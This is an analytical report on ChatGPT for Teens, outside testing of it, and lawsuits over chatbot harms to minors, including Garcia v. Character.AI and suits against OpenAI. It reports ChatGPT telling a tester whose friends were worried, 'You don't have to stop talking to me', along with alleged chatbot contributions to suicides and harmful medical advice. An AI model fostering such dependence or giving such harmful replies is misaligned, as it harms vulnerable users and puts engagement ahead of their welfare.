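OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It applies restrictions and extra features to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. It blocks romantic and sexual chat, is supposed to stop the chatbot from claiming to have feelings, and steers pupils towards working through their homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about possible self-harm or eating disorders.

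Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, said the company wanted ChatGPT for Teens to be safe even for families who don't use parental controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*). Her colleague Lauren Jonas argued in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* that without a safe space, teenagers would go to "a less safe model experience". Events after Character.AI's ban give that argument some support.

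Jain saw the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a sign of public pressure and asked OpenAI to "move beyond platitudes". According to So (2026), in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, she wanted the company to be open about how it builds its products and how it would implement the safeguards, and to commit to independent testing. "As long as these companies are self-policing," she said, "we will never be able to hold them to their word."

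Outside testers then spent five weeks running more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch, for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role play in the main set of tests, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound.

Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour at a time, and no parental alert arrived. OpenAI then told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked that long, but others had not, which weakens the result. OpenAI has since added the three-hour wait to its help page.

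Other results were mixed. Psychiatrists thought replies to 201 prompts should point to help. Among those replies, the share naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain the differences.

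ChatGPT also kept some of the friendly manner that Jain blames for users' attachment. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same words it had used before the launch.

The clearest failure was in estimating age. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but after about 1,000 prompts over seven days it had not switched any of the accounts to the teen version. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports a similar result from an audit of ChatGPT and four other chatbots the previous winter. When prompts stated or strongly implied a child's age, the chatbots estimated it correctly at least 93% of the time, yet none blocked a user under 13, although the companies' policies bar such children or require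 a parent's consent.

### Outside testing and the case for voluntary measures

Jain's request for independent testing is sensible, as Common Sense Media's work on ChatGPT for Teens shows. But she goes too far in saying nobody can hold a self-policing company to its word, because Common Sense Media did so using ordinary accounts. Outsiders still can't see a company's internal test results or make it fix the problems they find. Jain doesn't say who would do the testing or what would happen to a product that failed. Common Sense Media is a little more specific, asking OpenAI for access before and after each release and for the results of the company's own safety tests.

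One great advantage of voluntary measures over law is speed. Character.AI removed open-ended chat from teenagers' accounts within four weeks of announcing the change. A bill to ban AI companions for minors reached the US Senate the week of the announcement, but still had to go through the whole legislative process. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that the company was following a tradition of self-regulation in film and video games, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, encourages such choices. A company that restricts its own product also doesn't have to defend the restriction against a constitutional challenge, as a state might.

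Such measures can also improve products. Before ChatGPT for Teens existed, Common Sense Media credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" on safety for teenagers, but still warned them not to use it for emotional support. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* that he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else".

Farley's comparison with films has a weakness, however. An industry board rates American films, whereas Character.AI decided for itself what was safe for teenagers. A company can also reverse a voluntary measure as quickly as it adopts one, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o. Voluntary measures are worth having while legislators deliberate, but parents can't be sure they will last.

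## What does she expect lawsuits to change, and have they?

Jain went back to litigation because she had lost faith in legislatures. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that technology companies paid lobbyists to defeat bills, whoever was president, and that opponents immediately challenged any law that passed as unconstitutional. Since so much of the fight was ending up in court anyway, she decided to concentrate her work there.

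Her account of legislatures is now a little out of date. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. By May 2026, according to The Star, her complaint was instead that bad publicity and new laws requiring safeguards had not worked well enough. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, said in the same article that the US usually lets companies release new products and deals with the consequences later, partly through lawsuits.

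Jain doesn't think relying on lawsuits is a good system. Somebody usually has to get hurt before a court will hear the case. She discussed the problem with the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig in July 2025, on Center for Humane Technology's *AI is the Next Free Speech Battleground*. The center's written summary, *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?*, quotes her as calling the system "governance by litigation after the train wreck".

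### Treating a chatbot as a product

In the Garcia case, Jain and her colleagues argued that Character.AI is a product, like a car or a chair. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective and caused an injury, but not that its maker was careless. Garcia also sued for negligence, which does require proof of carelessness, and for deceptive trade practices.

Jain also argues that the harm was foreseeable, meaning a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected it. She told the Center for Humane Technology that there was "plenty of literature" on these dangers before Character.AI's founders left Google. Such literature is better evidence of a general risk than of anyone expecting a suicide.

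The argument is then about the app's design instead of its content. If Garcia had sued only over what the chatbot wrote to her son, the company could have answered that it was providing fiction, but that answer is harder to give to a complaint that the app never checked his age. Jain recommends this approach even in countries without a First Amendment, because a change in design reaches every user.

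### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online services from most liability for content that others provide. Jain said on the podcast in 2024 that it gave companies "full immunity" for harms their products cause. The Center for Humane Technology later published a correction noting that Congress has made exceptions for crimes such as sex trafficking and intellectual property theft.

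Another limit, more important to her cases, is that Section 230 covers other people's content but not replies from a company's own model. Carlton made this strong point on the podcast, but some legislators wanted to remove any doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, and that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting.

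The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. Jain is encouraged by a 2024 Supreme Court case, Moody v. NetChoice. The justices treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, but she pointed out that they distinguished those choices from cases in which AI generates the content or an algorithm tracks what users do. She wants lawyers to "seize the openings".

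Her arguments against Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection are in tension. Saying that the chatbot's words are the company's own helps get past Section 230, but it also makes them look more like the company's speech, which the First Amendment protects.

Character.AI had the opposite problem, and relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggests that this let the company avoid calling itself a publisher, a label that could hurt it in a defamation case. Jain called the argument "a back door" leading to "complete immunity". "A back door" is fair, but "complete immunity" goes too far, because even people with full free-speech rights can be liable for fraud or defamation.

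### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. In her *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused on almost every point. At that early stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a case, so Conway did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

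Conway held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and to the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the chatbots' human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

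On free speech, Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, so the back door Jain described was available to it. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She found that the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without adequately explaining how they were alike. She was postponing the question, and a later ruling could have gone the other way. Her order doesn't mention Section 230, so we can't tell from it whether Jain's argument gets past that law.

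Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, a failure to warn and unjust enrichment. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present during the conversations. Another claim relied on a Florida law against simulating sex online in front of a child under 16. Jain had acknowledged on the podcast that lawmakers had not written such laws with chatbots in mind. Conway allowed the claim to proceed after noting that both sides had offered only conclusory statements about it.

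The claims against Google survived too. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, and for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She thought Garcia's allegations about Google's internal research could support the claim that Google had that knowledge. Goldman replied that Google might have believed someone had since fixed the problems. He also worried that companies would stop supplying models to other developers if doing so made them liable for whatever those developers built.

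In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Jain said the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to hold technology companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove that the product was defective, but did not decide whether it was.

### The free-speech objection

Goldman thinks Conway's treatment of speech is plainly wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking. Others agreed that she erred, including the think tank AEI in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

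FIRE also supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. That widespread use is the best reason to worry about the order, because a government free to regulate a chatbot's answers could forbid the ones it disliked.

Goldman thinks design can't be separated from content, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. But you can describe a missing age check without quoting any messages. He answered that the First Amendment prevents governments from requiring age checks online. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, so this is no longer true in every case. His objection is stronger when applied to a chatbot's human mannerisms, such as writing "um", because the word is both a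 design feature and part of what the user reads.

Lessig would avoid the problem by denying that machine output is protected speech, since no human intends it. Goldman told the New York Times that engineers are the humans behind it, and that their choices about what a chatbot produces resemble a publisher's. The comparison is imperfect, because a publisher can read a book before selling it, but nobody at OpenAI reads a reply before the user does. Jain doesn't need Lessig's view to win, because a court could accept that the replies are speech and still hold a company liable for offering the app to children without a warning.

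### A settlement and no trial

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

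As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death. Any internal documents that Garcia's lawyers obtained may never become public. The settlement also doesn't bind other companies, and other judges can disagree with Conway. Carlton warned in 2024 that product liability law varies by state, so the same facts could lead to a different result elsewhere.

Settling did help later plaintiffs in one way, by leaving Conway's order standing without review by an appeals court. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) already cites the case as extending design-based claims from social media to chatbots. A trial might have served the public better, but it would have made the families relive their children's suffering in court with no certainty of winning.

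JURIST also quotes a broader objection from John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern. He argues that courts see the injuries AI causes more easily than its benefits, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His concern about strict liability is reasonable, but Garcia's negligence claims would have required proof of carelessness.

### The suits against OpenAI

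The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company answered that ChatGPT did not cause their son Adam's death, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that barring it from discussing self-harm, as the family demanded, would violate the First Amendment. The Star reported in May 2026 that this was still OpenAI's only legal response to the many lawsuits against it, most of which had been grouped in California state court as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI still denies liability for Adam's death, according to TIME's August profile of Jain.

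Goldman sees merit in OpenAI's defence because a psychological crisis rarely has a single traceable cause. Plaintiffs don't generally need to prove that a product was the only cause of an injury, but they do need to show that it made a real difference.

Newer suits go beyond suicide and delusion to medical advice. Sam Nelson's mother and her husband accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation. They want damages and a court order pausing ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload medical records. In July a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

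*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The eight states used the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Texas then sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection law on 23 October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These are all allegations, and the growing number of complaints doesn't prove any of them.

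Plaintiffs have got further against social media companies. They won a verdict against Instagram and YouTube in March 2026, and Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. Mobile Dev Memo's *Considering the future of Section 230 (with Ben Sperry)* discusses recent rulings in California and New Mexico that focus on product design, and whether this approach could permanently dismantle Section 230's protections. Jain's strategy therefore looks more promising than it did in 2024. But those companies mostly display other people's posts, so their cases can't settle whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

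### The results she hoped for

In November 2024, Jain hoped the Garcia case would push companies to install proper safeguards before launching a product. No court ordered Character.AI to do so, and in May 2026 she still said the industry's "original sin" was launching products without proper safety testing and oversight.

She also wanted disgorgement, which makes a company give up what it gained wrongfully. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun using this remedy against technology companies. Jain wasn't sure what it should mean for a chatbot. The company might have to destroy its model, give up the training data, or retrain the model.

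Conway's order allowed Garcia to seek to recover gains from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. But Conway rejected the theory that Google owed Garcia anything merely for gaining access to models trained on users' data, because she considered that benefit too indirect. The case settled before the court could consider remedies. A proposed class action from October 2026 may raise the issue again, since it accuses OpenAI of taking children's data without valid consent to train its models (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*).

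Her proposed moratorium for under-18s exists only in part. Character.AI itself chose to end open-ended chat for them, and Hawley's Senate bill to ban companion apps for minors would go further. Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, says he welcomes the bill.

Jain's best claim to success is in raising public awareness. Garcia (2025) cited her own complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's order in testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, so material from the lawsuit entered the legislative debate. In 2024, Jain pointed to a letter from 54 attorneys general calling for action on AI and children. By the end of October 2026, at least nine states had sued OpenAI.

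Jain later told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that she would like the law to impose a general duty of care on technology companies, so that legislators wouldn't have to list every possible harm in advance. She thought this unlikely, but said other litigators had told her that existing law might already contain a stronger duty. Conway's order supports their view, because she found that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty under Florida negligence law.

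Jain also hopes for important cases outside the US and Europe. She admires South Africa's constitution, finds Kenya's courts interesting, and was planning a meeting of litigators from around the world. So far, some chatbot plaintiffs from other countries have sued in the US instead. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued in California, where OpenAI is based, over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

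### Did the lawsuits cause Character.AI's age limit?

Jain uses Character.AI as evidence that suing works. When Sam Nelson's parents were deciding whether to sue, she told them that publicity had not changed OpenAI's behaviour but a lawsuit could. Character.AI had improved its safety practices and barred children from open-ended chat after Garcia sued.

Anand disagrees. He told TIME in November 2025 that the timing of the ban had nothing to do with the lawsuits, and stressed that Garcia sued before he became chief executive. He attributed the decision partly to new research suggesting that long-term chatbot use could be unhealthy or was not fully understood, and mentioned work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy.

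His arrival in June 2025 doesn't help him much, because Conway had let the Garcia case go ahead weeks earlier and the company still had to defend it. He also had a good legal reason not to link the ban to the suits while they were pending, since plaintiffs might have presented such a remark as an admission. Jain has an obvious interest in showing clients and donors that her cases get results.

The company's announcement gave somewhat different reasons. According to Futurism, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, and mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. But the lawsuits had produced much of the news coverage, and Garcia had testified before the Senate only six weeks earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the decision followed growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits".

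The lawsuits very probably contributed to the ban, at least by creating publicity and political pressure. Whether they were decisive is much less clear, because regulators were asking their own questions, the research Anand mentioned exists, and a full year passed between Garcia's suit and the ban. Internal emails from the autumn of 2025 might show what persuaded the company, but after the settlement they are unlikely to come out in the Garcia case.
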